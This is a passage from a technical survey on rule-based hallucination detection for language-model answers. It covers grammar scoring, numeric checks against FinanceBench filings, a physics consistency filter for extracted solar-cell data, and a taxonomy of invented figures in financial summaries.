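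| Rating | Example | Words | Kerb's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, incomprehensible | Tree happy run sky computer always | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1, severe errors | He go store yesterday buy milk not have | 8 | 0.8 |
| 2, understandable but flawed | The results was showing that experiment succeed good | 8 | 0.8 |
| 3, minor issues | The experiment demonstrated positive results, showing success in the implementation | 10 | 1.0 |
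| 4, flawless | The experiment yielded promising results, confirming the effectiveness of our approach | 11 | 1.0 |

The bad sentences score lower than the good ones only because they are shorter. Adding four more random words to the first example would raise its score to 1.

spaCy could do better on some of these. It marks "results" as plural and "was" as singular, so a simple rule on top of the parse would catch the disagreement in the third example. A rule that requires each sentence to have a main verb with a subject might reject the first. Full grammar checkers add many more rules of this kind, along with lists of exceptions for words such as "university" and "hour".

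Asking a language model to check the grammar isn't clearly an improvement. *M-GATE* (2026) tested models in many languages and found that they were close to chance at judging whether a sentence was correct. They tended to accept bad sentences more often than they rejected good ones.

### Whether good grammar says anything about truth

Even a perfect grammar checker would give all five museum sentences full marks. A grammar score can help detect hallucinations only if wrong answers tend to have more grammar errors than right ones.

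The best-known experiment on mixing the two qualities dates from 2023. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, and corrected the results by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. Some answers were correct, some had factual errors, and others had correct facts but the spelling or grammar mistakes of an English learner. Each type came in a long and a short version. Judges then compared the answers in pairs, 5,280 in all, and Wu and Aji turned their choices into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. These are the ratings for three of the long types:

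| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct facts, grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

GPT-4 rated answers with major factual errors above answers with grammar mistakes. The 90-point gap between their ratings means that the answer with factual errors would be expected to win about 63% of direct comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The experts' ratings instead give the answer with grammar mistakes about 78%, although the experts judged only 200 of the pairs. Crowd workers rated the two almost equally.

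When Wu and Aji asked GPT-4 to rate accuracy alone, the order reversed. The answers with grammar mistakes got 1018 and those with major factual errors got 794. Wu and Aji therefore recommend separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language.

Kerb's script instead averages five scores into an "overall quality score". By the published formulas, the quantum answer gets 0 for faithfulness and fails the hallucination check, but still scores 0.66 overall, partly because it gets full marks for coherence and fluency.

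The judges in that experiment are long out of date, but the form of an answer can still affect more recent models' judgments. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that most models prefer an answer in English to one in another language, regardless of which is correct, and that fluency alone doesn't explain the preference.

Wu and Aji created their errors deliberately, so the experiment can't show how often bad grammar and false claims occur together in ordinary answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used models' answers to real legal questions. It found a correlation of only 0.08 between an answer's relevancy and its correctness, and concluded that "Fluency does not imply correctness". Relevancy isn't grammar, though, so the result is more direct evidence against scoring overlap with the question, as VRTY does, than against checking grammar.

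In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's national chamber that hears procurement appeals. Their factual correctness averaged 72%, and their legal reasoning was right less than 40% of the time. The exam committee worried that the answers' "deceptive fluency" could mislead inexperienced lawyers.

Research on fake news suggests that writing style is a better guide to where a text comes from than to whether it is true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which style features separated extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, but detected fake news with an F1 of only 0.46.

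Many benchmarks can't settle the question because their makers require false answers to be fluent. Qiu and colleagues had three language models score each altered text on fluency, naturalness and other qualities, and kept only texts that all three rated highly. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. The English averages were 12.14 for false texts and 11.05 for correct ones, and the Chinese averages were 16.74 and 16.67. The small English gap may have nothing to do with grammar, since a model that has learned that Red Axes are Israeli will assign a low probability to "Norwegian" even in a grammatical sentence.

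*K-FinHallu* (2026), a benchmark for Korean financial chatbots, changes only key words or phrases and discards training examples that sound unnatural. *HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also filters its examples for clarity, fluency and coherence. This filtering makes sense for testing detectors on difficult cases, but it removes the garbled answers that a grammar check could catch.

### Garbled and cut-off answers

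Such answers are more common in some languages than others. For *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) collected more than 7,000 answers to questions about scientific papers in nine languages, and native speakers marked factual errors and fluency separately. The main problem was factual errors in English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Bengali, and poor fluency in Gujarati and Telugu. Malayalam answers were split fairly evenly among the four combinations of fluent or not and factual or not. The answers came from fairly small open models, many with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 probably write these languages better.

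Sinha and colleagues define a hallucination as an answer that is fluent but false, so bad grammar is evidence against a hallucination, even though the answer may be useless. They ran six existing detectors on all the answers and then on only the fluent ones. They scored the detectors with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinations and for other answers. All six scored higher overall on the fluent answers. In Telugu, one detector's score rose from 0.093 to 0.411. The results were still poor, and part of the improvement may come from the different mix of answers, but the improvement suggests that it could help to remove garbled text with a fluency check before checking facts.

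Kerb isn't suited to that job in Telugu, because its article rule and its lists of common words are for English. Its repetition rule makes sense for long answers. If a model gets stuck in a loop and produces the same word 30 times in a 200-word answer, the word exceeds the limit of 20 and the answer loses 0.2. But the answer still scores 0.8, the same as a correct six-word sentence. A developer couldn't tell the two apart from the list of issues that comes with the score, because the list contains only "Excessive word repetition" for both.

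Cut-off answers need a separate check. Kerb gives the unfinished answer "The refund period for this product is" 0.8, the same score it would give a complete sentence of that length. A missing full stop is a simple warning sign, and a parse could show that the verb has nothing after it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instructs its fluency judge to rate only the visible part of a truncated answer, so a good fluency score there doesn't mean that the answer is complete. Kerb also penalizes some complete answers because it splits text at every full stop. It splits "The plan costs $9.99." into "The plan costs $9" and "99", then takes off 0.15 because one of the two pieces has fewer than three words.

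## FinanceBench: checking the numbers in answers about company filings

Word counts like Kerb's often miss a changed date or amount, which numeric checks are meant to catch. Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) gives the results of six numeric checks that a British consultancy ran in July 2026 on answers about company filings. People had already marked the answers right or wrong. None of the checks calls a language model. The best one caught 57% of the wrong answers, but more than half of the answers it flagged were right.

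Tesseract Academy is the trading name of Kampakis and Co Ltd, which sells AI, data and survey services to public bodies in the UK and the EU. Stylianos Kampakis, a statistician, and Fabio Rovai run it. The company describes the code as public and says that two commands regenerate every figure, but web searches in December 2026 did not find the repository. The published rates are precise enough to calculate the number of answers behind each one.

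### Answers that people had already marked

The answers come from FinanceBench, a set of 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the US, which Islam, Kannappan and colleagues introduced in *FINANCEBENCH* (2023). The team released 150 of the questions, each with a gold answer (the one that counts as correct), the evidence for it and the page where that evidence appears. In November 2023 they ran these 150 questions through 16 configurations of GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 2 and Claude 2. Depending on the configuration, the model was given no documents, passages found by a search, a whole filing or exactly the right pages.

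A member of the team then marked each of the 2,400 answers. Of these, 1,135 were correct, 528 were incorrect and 737 were refusals. Islam and colleagues accepted small rounding errors, answers in billions where the question asked for millions, and valid answers that differed from the gold answer. But they marked a right answer as incorrect if its logic contradicted the evidence.

Tesseract Academy kept the 1,617 answers that attempted a figure, of which 505 (31.2%) were wrong. At least 801 of the 1,617 respond to questions that don't ask for a number, such as whether 3M is a capital-intensive business, and mention a figure in passing. Only 51 of the 150 questions have a number as their gold answer, and the 16 configurations can give at most 816 answers to those.

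These are the results of the six checks as counts:

| The check flags an answer if | Flags | Wrong answers flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its figure is missing from the cited page | 638 | 290 | 45.5% | 57.4% |
| its figure is missing from the whole filing | 66 | 18 | 27.3% | 3.6% |
| its figure is missing from the page and simple arithmetic can't produce it | 9 | 2 | 22.2% | 0.4% |
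| it states a calculation with the wrong result | 22 | 20 | 90.9% | 4.0% |
| its figure has the wrong scale | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| it gives a percentage as a ratio | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |

### Searching the cited page

The main check looks for the answer's figure on the page that FinanceBench gives as evidence.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 290 | 215 | 505 |
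| Right answers | 348 | 764 | 1,112 |
| Total | 638 | 979 | 1,617 |

If a product showed users only the 979 unflagged answers, 78.0% of them would be right, compared with 68.8% of all 1,617. It would also withhold 39.5% of the answers, including 348 right ones. The AUROC is 0.63, only a little better than guessing. A company could instead have someone review the 638 flagged answers. Even if the reviewer corrected every mistake among them, 215 of the 1,617 answers, or 13%, would still be wrong.

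Recall varied from 0.31 to 0.79 across the 16 configurations. Precision was 0.93 for a configuration with 78% of its answers wrong and 0.21 for one with 11% wrong. The first was presumably Llama 2 searching all the filings at once, which gave 104 wrong answers and 29 right ones. The difference in error rates explains most of the gap in precision. Overall, the check flags 57.4% of wrong answers and 31.3% of right ones. At those rates, its precision would be 0.87 with 78% of answers wrong and 0.18 with 11% wrong. For a newer model that gets 5% of its answers wrong, about one flag in eleven would be a real error.

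A bigger problem with applying the result to a product is that the program relies on a page that an annotator chose as evidence. It isn't given the gold answer, but nobody marks even the right page for a live question. Tesseract Academy advises developers to search the passage that the chatbot retrieved, which is a different test. Suppose a user asks about 2022, and the chatbot retrieves the 2021 accounts and copies a figure from them correctly. Checking the figure against the retrieved passage would confirm it, even though the annotator's page would probably expose the error.

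Retrieval mistakes mattered a lot in FinanceBench. Llama 2 answered 70% of the questions wrongly when it had to search all the filings and 54% when it searched only the right one. So the recall of 57.4% may well be higher than a developer would get using the retrieved passage.

### Searching the whole filing

A developer who doesn't know the right page might search the entire filing. That cuts the flags from 638 to 66 and the wrong answers among them from 290 to 18. Precision is then 27.3%, slightly below the base rate of 31.2%, so flagging answers at random would work about as well.

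Filings contain so many numbers that a short figure such as 12 or 9.5 is likely to occur somewhere, in a footnote or a table about something else. The median filing in the set has 1,270 distinct numbers, compared with 69 on the cited page. Of the wrong answers, 272 gave a figure that was missing from the cited page but present elsewhere in the filing.

Tesseract Academy attributes these matches to coincidence, but some probably occur because the model copied a real number from the wrong place in the filing. For example, it might report last year's revenue, or one division's revenue instead of the total. A check that searches the whole filing for the number would accept either error.

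The same thing happens outside finance. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) compared the numbers reported in research papers written by AI agents with the files from the agents' own experiments. About four in five of the unsupported numbers occurred in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A check for whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. In one paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, and the entry whose label fitted best was a configuration setting.

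Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better check that still uses no model. It first finds every entry that rounds to the reported number. It then compares C, the set of content words around the number in the paper, with E, the set of words in the entry's labels and file name:

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words in both sets and |C ∪ E| is the number of words in either. If the paper has eight words around the number and the entry has six, with three in common, the score is 3/√(11 × 8) = 0.32. The square root includes |C ∪ E| so that long, general labels don't match everything.

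The program then repeats the search with ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002. The check certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score. If a decoy scores just as high, the match could easily be chance. The entry for 0.1000 scored 0.11, so the check didn't certify it. An entropy of 0.8749 bits passed with a score of 0.38, because the files contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits".

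Human annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the check certified, or 92%. But the check certified only 23% of the numbers, and annotators could also trace 57% of the uncertified numbers in one sample and 72% in another. The check is therefore useful for confirming numbers but unreliable for flagging hallucinated ones. A developer could adapt the method to filings by comparing the words in an answer with the row label and column heading for each matching number, though nobody has tested that on FinanceBench.

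### Figures that an answer calculates

One FinanceBench question asks how many times the power company AES sold its inventory in 2022. The answer is 9.5, the cost of sales ($10,069 million) divided by the inventory ($1,055 million). Company accounts list the two inputs but not the ratio, so searching the page for 9.5 will usually flag this correct answer, just as a number check rejects the correct yearly total in the $40 example.

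Of the benchmark's 51 numeric gold answers, 32 don't appear in the cited evidence at any scale, because they are ratios, averages or other calculated measures. Answers to questions that call for judgment also contain calculated figures. For example, the gold answer on whether 3M is capital-intensive supports its "no" with three ratios. Correct calculations like these probably account for many of the 348 false alarms.

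They also make one of the study's better results hard to interpret. On the 51 questions with numeric answers, recall rises from 0.574 to 0.725, but Tesseract Academy doesn't report the precision. For 32 of the 51, even a perfect answer would normally trigger a flag.

To reduce false alarms, Tesseract Academy tried excusing any figure that simple arithmetic can produce from the numbers cited. This cleared 629 of the 638 flagged answers, including 341 of the 348 false alarms but also 288 of the 290 correct flags.

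The reason is that a few numbers can produce many results. Ten numbers form 45 pairs, and each pair has a sum, a difference, a product and two quotients, for up to 225 results. The 69 numbers on a typical page give up to 11,730. After rounding, almost any figure with only a few digits will be close to one of them. A wrong inventory ratio of 8.5 could pass because two unrelated numbers on the page happen to differ by 8.5.

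The data support calling the remedy useless, because it excuses nearly every answer, but they don't show that it is more likely to excuse wrong answers than right ones. Tesseract Academy calls it "worse than useless" because 45.8% of the excused answers were wrong, compared with 22.2% of the rest. But the rest were only nine answers, two of them wrong, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 60%. Nine answers drawn at random from the 638 would include two or fewer wrong ones about 14% of the time. The nine may also not be independent, since 16 configurations answered each question.

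### Checking the arithmetic

If an answer includes its calculation, a program can redo the arithmetic. An answer with "10,069 / 1,055 = 8.5" fails, whatever the filing contains. This check flagged 22 answers, 1.4% of the total, and 20 of them were wrong. Tesseract Academy recommends blocking such answers instead of sending them for review. That seems reasonable, but with only 22 flags, the check's precision could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%.

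The check finds few errors because it flags an answer only when the answer states a complete calculation and gets it wrong. If a model divides the wrong year's cost of sales by the inventory but does the division correctly, the answer passes. These models date from 2023, and current ones make fewer arithmetic errors, so the check would probably flag even fewer answers today.

To catch a correct calculation that uses the wrong inputs, a checker has to determine the formula before it looks at the answer. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) does this for filings with XBRL tags, machine-readable labels that give each figure's meaning, period and unit. It takes the formula from the question, from the filing's tags or text, or from a list of standard definitions. It then looks up each input by its tag, calculates the result and compares it with the answer. If it can't establish the formula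 or an input, it gives no verdict. For AES, it would accept 9.5 only as the result of dividing cost of sales by inventory for 2022.

Hall and colleagues tested the system on 67 numeric FinanceBench questions with answers from six models. It accepted no answer known to be wrong. For GPT-5.5, it accepted 34 correct answers, rejected 6 correct answers and gave no verdict on 20 questions. Depending on the model, it reached a verdict on 49% to 82% of the questions. Some of this success depends on preparation for the benchmark, since 19 of the 59 measures in the system's list of definitions are specific to FinanceBench. The system also uses a language model to interpret the question, so it costs more to run than a surface check.

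### Scale, rounding and percentages

The two checks on scale and units caught no wrong answers. The scale check flagged seven answers, all of them right, and the check for percentages given as ratios flagged none. Tesseract Academy rightly reports both as null results. The marking rules may partly explain them, because Islam and colleagues accepted billions in place of millions, so flagging such an answer counts as a false alarm.

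Scale errors can be common under other conditions. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) gave ten small open models 1,000 questions about recent filings and told them to return a value, its scale, a page number and an exact quotation containing the number. A program then checked that the page was one of those supplied, that the quotation was genuine and that the value occurred in it. In total, 944 wrong answers to answerable questions passed every check, and 57% of them had the right digits with the wrong scale or unit. Financial tables typically have "in millions" printed once, above the columns, so a quoted row doesn't show whether 3,145 is in thousands, millions or billions.

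Because answers may be rounded, a developer has to choose how closely numbers must match. FinanceBench gives Amcor's trade receivables as $1,616 million, while the balance sheet has 1,615.9, so a program that required an exact match would flag the gold answer. But wrong figures can also be close to the true value, which makes them harder to detect. *FinGround* (2026) describes a trained detector for financial claims whose recall fell to 71.4% on 50 invented figures within 5% of the true value. Adding numerical tolerance thresholds caught 89% of such near misses, but raised the false positive rate by 8.3 percentage points.

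FinanceBench gives each gold answer in both its question file and its files of model answers. For 15 of the 51 numeric questions, or a tenth of all 150 questions, the two versions differ by a factor of exactly 100. For instance, Activision Blizzard's average capital spending as a share of revenue is 1.9% in the question file and 0.019 in the files of model answers. A person would see that these are equal, but a program that drops the percent sign and compares 1.9 with 0.019 would mark a correct answer wrong. The mismatch probably didn't affect Tesseract Academy's main table, which relies on marks from people.

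Page numbers can cause a similar mistake. Tesseract Academy located 187 of the evidence pages and found every one a page later in the PDF than its number suggests, because the count starts at 0. It lists this as a defect, although the notes to Patronus AI's *FinanceBench* release do state that the numbering starts at 0. The appendix to the original paper, however, states that it starts at 1. A developer who trusted the appendix would search the page before the right one, so a check that depends on a single page wouldn't work.

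### The right page and the wrong number

A number check can pass a wrong answer even when it searches only the right line. One of Nandula's questions asks for Bank of America's net change in derivatives in the first nine months of 2025. The row contains four figures for different periods: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. The correct figure is 3,145, but the model gave −2,874 and quoted the row accurately, so the answer passed. Errors that used a figure from the wrong period or column of the right line made up 30% of the 944.

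Nandula also tested having the program tell a model which check it failed and let it try again. Accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of wrong answers that passed never fell. With Microsoft's Phi-4, 16 of 177 second attempts turned into wrong answers that passed, because a model can satisfy the check by finding a line that contains its wrong number. Reasoning before answering worked better. It reduced these errors in all five ranked models with a reasoning mode, but made them generate 8 to 67 times as much text.

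Larger models make the same kind of mistake. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about how many shares in the games company Take-Two the investment group Point72 held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing lists that number as the holding of one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645. A check that looks for the number in the filing accepts the answer, even if it searches only the row that the model cited.

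Zhu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 540 questions. They checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it meant what the answer claimed. The models rarely miscopied a number. Of the claims that failed at least one check, 67.5% to 81.8% had a correctly copied or calculated number with the wrong meaning, such as the wrong company, period, unit or accounting item. On questions about group holdings, about 91% of the claims passed the number check, but fewer than half also had the right meaning. Ordinary questions should produce fewer errors, because these questions deliberately include traps and the search tool often failed to find all the evidence.

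Nandula suggests making the model quote the column heading and the statement of units along with the row. A program could then check that the heading for 3,145 covers the nine months to September 2025. The program would need to know which heading belongs to which figure, and a plain search of the page's text doesn't show that.

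## Solar-cell data and financial summaries: when a number can be matched

A number copied from the wrong place is easier to catch when it and the numbers around it have to satisfy an equation. For example, a solar cell's efficiency can be calculated from three other measurements and the strength of the light. Shabih, Näsström and colleagues (2026) use this relationship in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* to check data that a language model extracts from research papers on solar cells made with perovskites, a family of light-absorbing crystals.

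Researchers entered about 42,400 solar cells by hand in an earlier database, which covers the literature only up to 2021. For the new one, Claude Sonnet 4 reads each paper and fills in a form for every cell described there. Two checks then run without a model. One searches the paper for each value, and the other tests the equation. Searching suits this task better than it suited FinanceBench because the model is only supposed to copy values. In FinanceBench, searching the cited page flagged many correct calculations.

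### Allowing for rounding, fractions and units

For an extracted efficiency of 21.3%, the program accepts "21.3" or "21.30", the rounded "21%" or the fraction "0.213". For a voltage of 0.548 volts it also accepts "548", because many authors use millivolts. If it finds none of these forms in the paper, it treats the value as a hallucination and deletes it.

Each allowance prevents false alarms but lets some errors through. If a paper contains "21%", the program accepts an invented 20.8%, since that rounds to 21%. If the search for "548" ignores the unit, a wavelength of 548 nanometres would count as a match for the voltage.

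A percentage tolerance can be even looser. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, score summaries partly on their numbers and accept any number within 5% of one in the source. This correctly matches "approximately 2.5 million" to 2,487,000. But for an efficiency of 21.3%, it would accept anything from about 20.2% to 22.4%, a wide range for a measurement that researchers report to a tenth of a percentage point.

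The right tolerance therefore depends on the kind of number. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a proposal from the World Bank, lets the data provider or the developer choose among several rules. Drug doses might have to match exactly, while growth rates might have to match to one decimal place. A looser rule applies only if the text includes a word such as "about". It accepts a number v for a true value v* if:

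|v − v*| ≤ max(δ, ρ|v*|)

δ is an absolute tolerance and ρ is a relative one. The World Bank puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 5.7%. With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 5%, the largest allowed difference is 0.285, so "about 5.9%" passes and "about 6%" fails. "5.9%" without "about" also fails, because it presents an approximation as the exact figure.

### Four numbers that have to agree

A search can't show whether a value belongs to the right cell. Papers often compare several cells and scatter their measurements across text and tables, so a model can easily combine the voltage of one with the current of another. The equation can expose such a mixture:

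efficiency = (current density × voltage × fill factor) / incoming light power

The current density and voltage are the cell's maximum values, which it can't reach at the same time. The fill factor is the share of their product that the cell delivers at its best operating point. Shabih and colleagues assume standard test light of 100 milliwatts per square centimetre and discard an entry if the calculated and reported efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points.

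Suppose a paper reports an efficiency of 21.1% for a cell with a current density of 24.0 milliamps per square centimetre, a voltage of 1.10 volts and a fill factor of 80%. The calculation gives:

(24.0 × 1.10 × 0.80) / 100 = 0.2112, or 21.12%

The difference is 0.02 points, so the entry passes. If the model takes a voltage of 1.05 volts from another cell in the same paper, the result is 20.16% and the entry fails, even though a search of the paper would find all four numbers. The equation also catches scale errors. Recording the voltage as 1,100 volts instead of 1,100 millivolts would give an efficiency of 21,120%.

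Small errors still pass. With the other values fixed, the voltage could be wrong by about 0.01 volts in either direction. A bigger problem is that the equation checks only whether the four numbers are consistent with each other. If the model copies all four from the wrong solar cell, they still pass, and the database then lists one material's performance under another.

### Why 99.6% isn't an accuracy rate

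Shabih and colleagues found that 99.6% of 4,279 model-extracted entries satisfied the equation, compared with 82.2% of 40,640 manual entries. The program had already discarded model-extracted entries that failed the equation, but nobody had applied that filter to the manual ones, so the gap is not strong evidence that the model is more accurate than people. If the curators deleted every manual entry that failed, the remaining 33,400 or so would score 100% without anyone correcting a value.

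About 17 of the model-extracted entries (0.4%) failed the comparison. They probably passed the admission test because it assumes standard light, whereas the comparison code, *Physics Consistency Filter* from the German research-data consortium FAIRmat, divides by the light intensity recorded for each cell. Shabih and colleagues trace nearly all of these failures to wrongly extracted light intensities.

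That code also leaves out any entry with a missing value. Of the 8,021 model-extracted entries in its data, 2,308 have no light intensity, compared with 75 of about 43,100 manual entries. The 99.6% therefore covers little more than half of the entries the model extracted.

A manual entry that fails isn't necessarily a copying error either. The original paper may contain a mistake that the curator copied accurately. Many manual entries are also averages over several cells, and averages don't have to satisfy the equation. Take one cell with a current density of 20, a voltage of 1.0 and a fill factor of 60%, and another with 24, 1.1 and 80%. Their efficiencies are 12.0% and 21.1%, which average 16.6%. Applying the equation to the average current density, voltage and fill factor gives 16.2%, so a correct entry would fail.

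A better measure of accuracy comes from a separate test on 101 cells in 20 papers, which compared the model's raw output with answers that experts had settled on. Of the values Claude Sonnet 4 extracted, 95.0% of efficiencies, 95.8% of current densities, 94.4% of voltages and 93.0% of fill factors were correct. But it found only about half of the current densities and voltages in the reference answers. The 13 experts who first annotated the papers all agreed in only 13% of cases. This test, rather than the 99.6% figure, is the evidence that the model may well match human curators.

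### Labels, totals and dates

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software vendor FlowX.AI that extracts data from invoices and insurance claims. The system searches the document for each extracted value, first for an exact match and then for an approximate one, and gives a higher score to an amount near the expected label, such as "Total:" or "Amount Due:". It also checks whether the line items add up to the subtotal, whether tax and total agree, and whether the invoice date comes before the due date.

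The label gives the program some evidence of what a number means. If an invoice has a subtotal of $100, tax of $20 and an amount due of $120, a plain search would accept $100 as the amount due, but a label check would give it a lower score. The developer has to match labels carefully, because a search for "total:" that ignores capitals also finds "Subtotal:". Răduță and colleagues don't measure how well any of this works, and their case study uses an imaginary insurer and illustrative figures.

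Models can also satisfy a consistency rule by making something up. *LAVA* (2026), on auditing financial documents, describes a model that invented a deduction to make the arithmetic match the stated total. This would pass a totals check, but a search would probably catch it because the deduction isn't in the document. In another case, the document had no start date, so the model used the payment date, 14 October 2011. That date would pass a search because it appears in the document, and it would pass a date-order rule because it comes before the end date, 15 October. Only a label check could detect that the date belongs to the payment.

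A person or program also has to decide which numbers belong together. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes eleven kinds of arithmetic check on scientific papers, including whether table rows match their totals and percentages add up to 100. Language models first extract the numbers from the paper, and then plain code does the arithmetic. The solar-cell form has a separate field for each quantity, so checking it doesn't require extracting the numbers again, although a language model had to fill in the fields first.

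### Three levels of invented figures

A summary has no such fields, and it can include figures that nobody asked for. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, sort the numerical hallucinations in financial summaries by how hard they are to detect:

| Level | What the model invents | Example | How a program looks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | an amount with a currency | "USD 1.3 billion" | search for currency signs next to numbers |
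| Covert-explicit | an amount without a currency | "3.3 billion" | extract numbers and compare them with the source |
| Covert-implicit | a claim about quantity without an amount | "revenue increased" | search for phrases about trends, states and comparisons |

The paper's introduction gives "growth of 11%" as an example of the middle level, but its detailed definitions put unsupported percentages in the hardest level.

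Li and Liu tested three versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small open model from 2023. The first was the original. They trained the second on 1,000 examples of financial writing tasks and gave the third version additional training on 500 questions about financial concepts and 2,000 calculation exercises. Each version summarized 240 texts, 160 synthetic and 80 from real annual reports. Half of the texts contained amounts, and the other half did not but could include percentages.

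These are the shares of summaries that the program flagged. The last two columns compare its flags with two people's judgments of the outputs for 50 of the texts, leaving out cases where the two people disagreed.

| Level | Original model | Financial writing | Writing, concepts and calculations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% | 93% | 99% |
| Covert-explicit | 3.3% | 34.6% | 45.8% | 95% | 53% |
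| Covert-implicit | 17.9% | 3.8% | 13.3% | 68% | 54% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% instead of 90.8%, but the detailed counts (218 of 240) support the lower figure. The detailed counts also put the original model's overt rate at 6.3%, not 5.4%. Neither discrepancy affects the main result, that financial training made the model invent amounts in most of its summaries.

One source text reports revenue growth of 142% at a data-centre business and gives no monetary amounts. The original model repeated the 142% correctly. The version trained on financial writing changed it to 13% and added revenue of "USD 1.3 billion" and operating cash flow of "USD 1038 million". It had apparently learned in training which figures a financial summary usually contains, and added them without a basis in the source. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" occurred in 97% of its summaries.

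Overt hallucinations are easiest to detect when the source contains no amounts, because any amount in the summary is then unsupported and the program doesn't have to match anything. The two people agreed on every overt case in such texts. When the source does contain amounts, formatting can interfere with matching. The program flagged 14 of the original model's 40 summaries of real excerpts with amounts, and Li and Liu attribute these flags to amounts that the model had copied correctly.

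The middle row of the table is less informative than it looks. For texts without amounts, the program found no covert-explicit hallucinations in any summary, although people found many, and 32 of its 34 misses were in this group. For texts with amounts, the two trained models have exactly as many covert-explicit cases as overt ones, probably because the program counted the "3.3 billion" in "USD 3.3 billion" a second time.

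### Claims without digits

"Margins remained stable" contains no number, but financial figures could disprove it. If a company's operating profit rises in a year from $100 million to $107 million and its revenue from $500 million to $540 million, its operating margin goes from 20.0% to 19.8%, which most people would call stable. To check the phrase, a program would have to work out that "margins" refers to operating profit divided by revenue, find both figures for both years, calculate the two margins and decide how much change still counts as stable.

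Li and Liu use a much simpler rule. The program has a list of typical phrases and takes the main word from each one it finds, such as "increased", "stable" or "declined". If exactly that word occurs anywhere in the source, the claim counts as supported. Suppose the source is "Operating margins remained stable while revenue declined", and the list covers all the phrases below:

| Summary | Correct? | Result |
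|---|---|---|
| Operating margins remained stable. | yes | supported |
| Operating margins increased. | no | flagged |
| Revenue remained stable. | no | supported |
| Operating margins declined. | no | supported |
| Revenue decreased. | yes | flagged |

The rule gets only the first two right. Like Kerb's word count, it rejects synonyms and does not check which word goes with which subject. For texts with amounts, the program flags a phrase only if it has also found an invented amount in the same summary. If a table shows that revenue fell and the summary's only mistake is "revenue increased", the program does not flag it.

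The rule did worst on the original model's summaries of synthetic texts without amounts, flagging 33 of 80. Li and Liu attribute this to the model faithfully repeating phrases such as "remained stable" from the source. But under the rule they describe, a word that occurs in the source can't trigger a flag, so either the code works differently or the model changed the wording. In the data-centre example, the source has "up 142%" and the original model wrote "increase of 142%". The word "increase" isn't in the source, so the rule would flag a correct summary if its list includes that phrase.

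People found this level difficult too. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.45, compared with 0.88 for overt hallucinations. The rule's 68% precision and 54% recall exclude the cases they disagreed on, so it would probably do worse on a full set of summaries.

### When matching works

Matching works best when the model should have copied the number. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tests tools that reword AI-written text so that it seems human. The facts should survive the rewording, so a checker can compare names and numbers before and after. It compares numbers by value, so $1.9 billion matches 1,900 million. In an audit, 26 of its 31 flags were correct and it missed two changes, for a precision of 84% and a recall of 93%. Two of the disputed flags were exact conversions, such as "two decades" to "twenty years", which its rules count as changes.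 If the model has to calculate the number, the checker needs an equation and the right inputs, which the solar-cell database provides.

The program also needs the number's intended source and unit. Solatorio makes the model attach each number to a record that specifies the measure, the country or other subject, the date and the unit. The program compares the number with that record alone, so a match elsewhere in the data doesn't count, and it leaves any number without a record unverified. A wrong number can still pass if the model chooses the wrong record. For example, if a sentence about Indonesia gives the Philippines' growth rate and the model attaches the Philippines' record, the number matches.

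Finally, a number search needs a number to match, and a phrase like "margins remained stable" contains none. When the source contains no numbers, Katwe and colleagues leave the number score undefined and calculate the overall score from names and relationships. This skips the number check in a case where an invented amount would be easy to catch. A developer could add a rule that flags any amount in a summary when the source contains none.

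## HaluEval: a four-signal score with 96% recall, and what it measured

A number check and a word count miss different errors, so combining them might catch more. *I Got 96% Recall on LLM Hallucination Detection With No ML Model*, a May 2026 blog post by Ritika, adds four simple checks into one score in about 50 lines of Python. On 10,000 answers from the HaluEval dataset, the more sensitive of its two settings caught 96% of the false ones. There is no reason to doubt the figure, but much of it probably comes from how the dataset's makers obtained their true and false answers.

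### Where the answers came from

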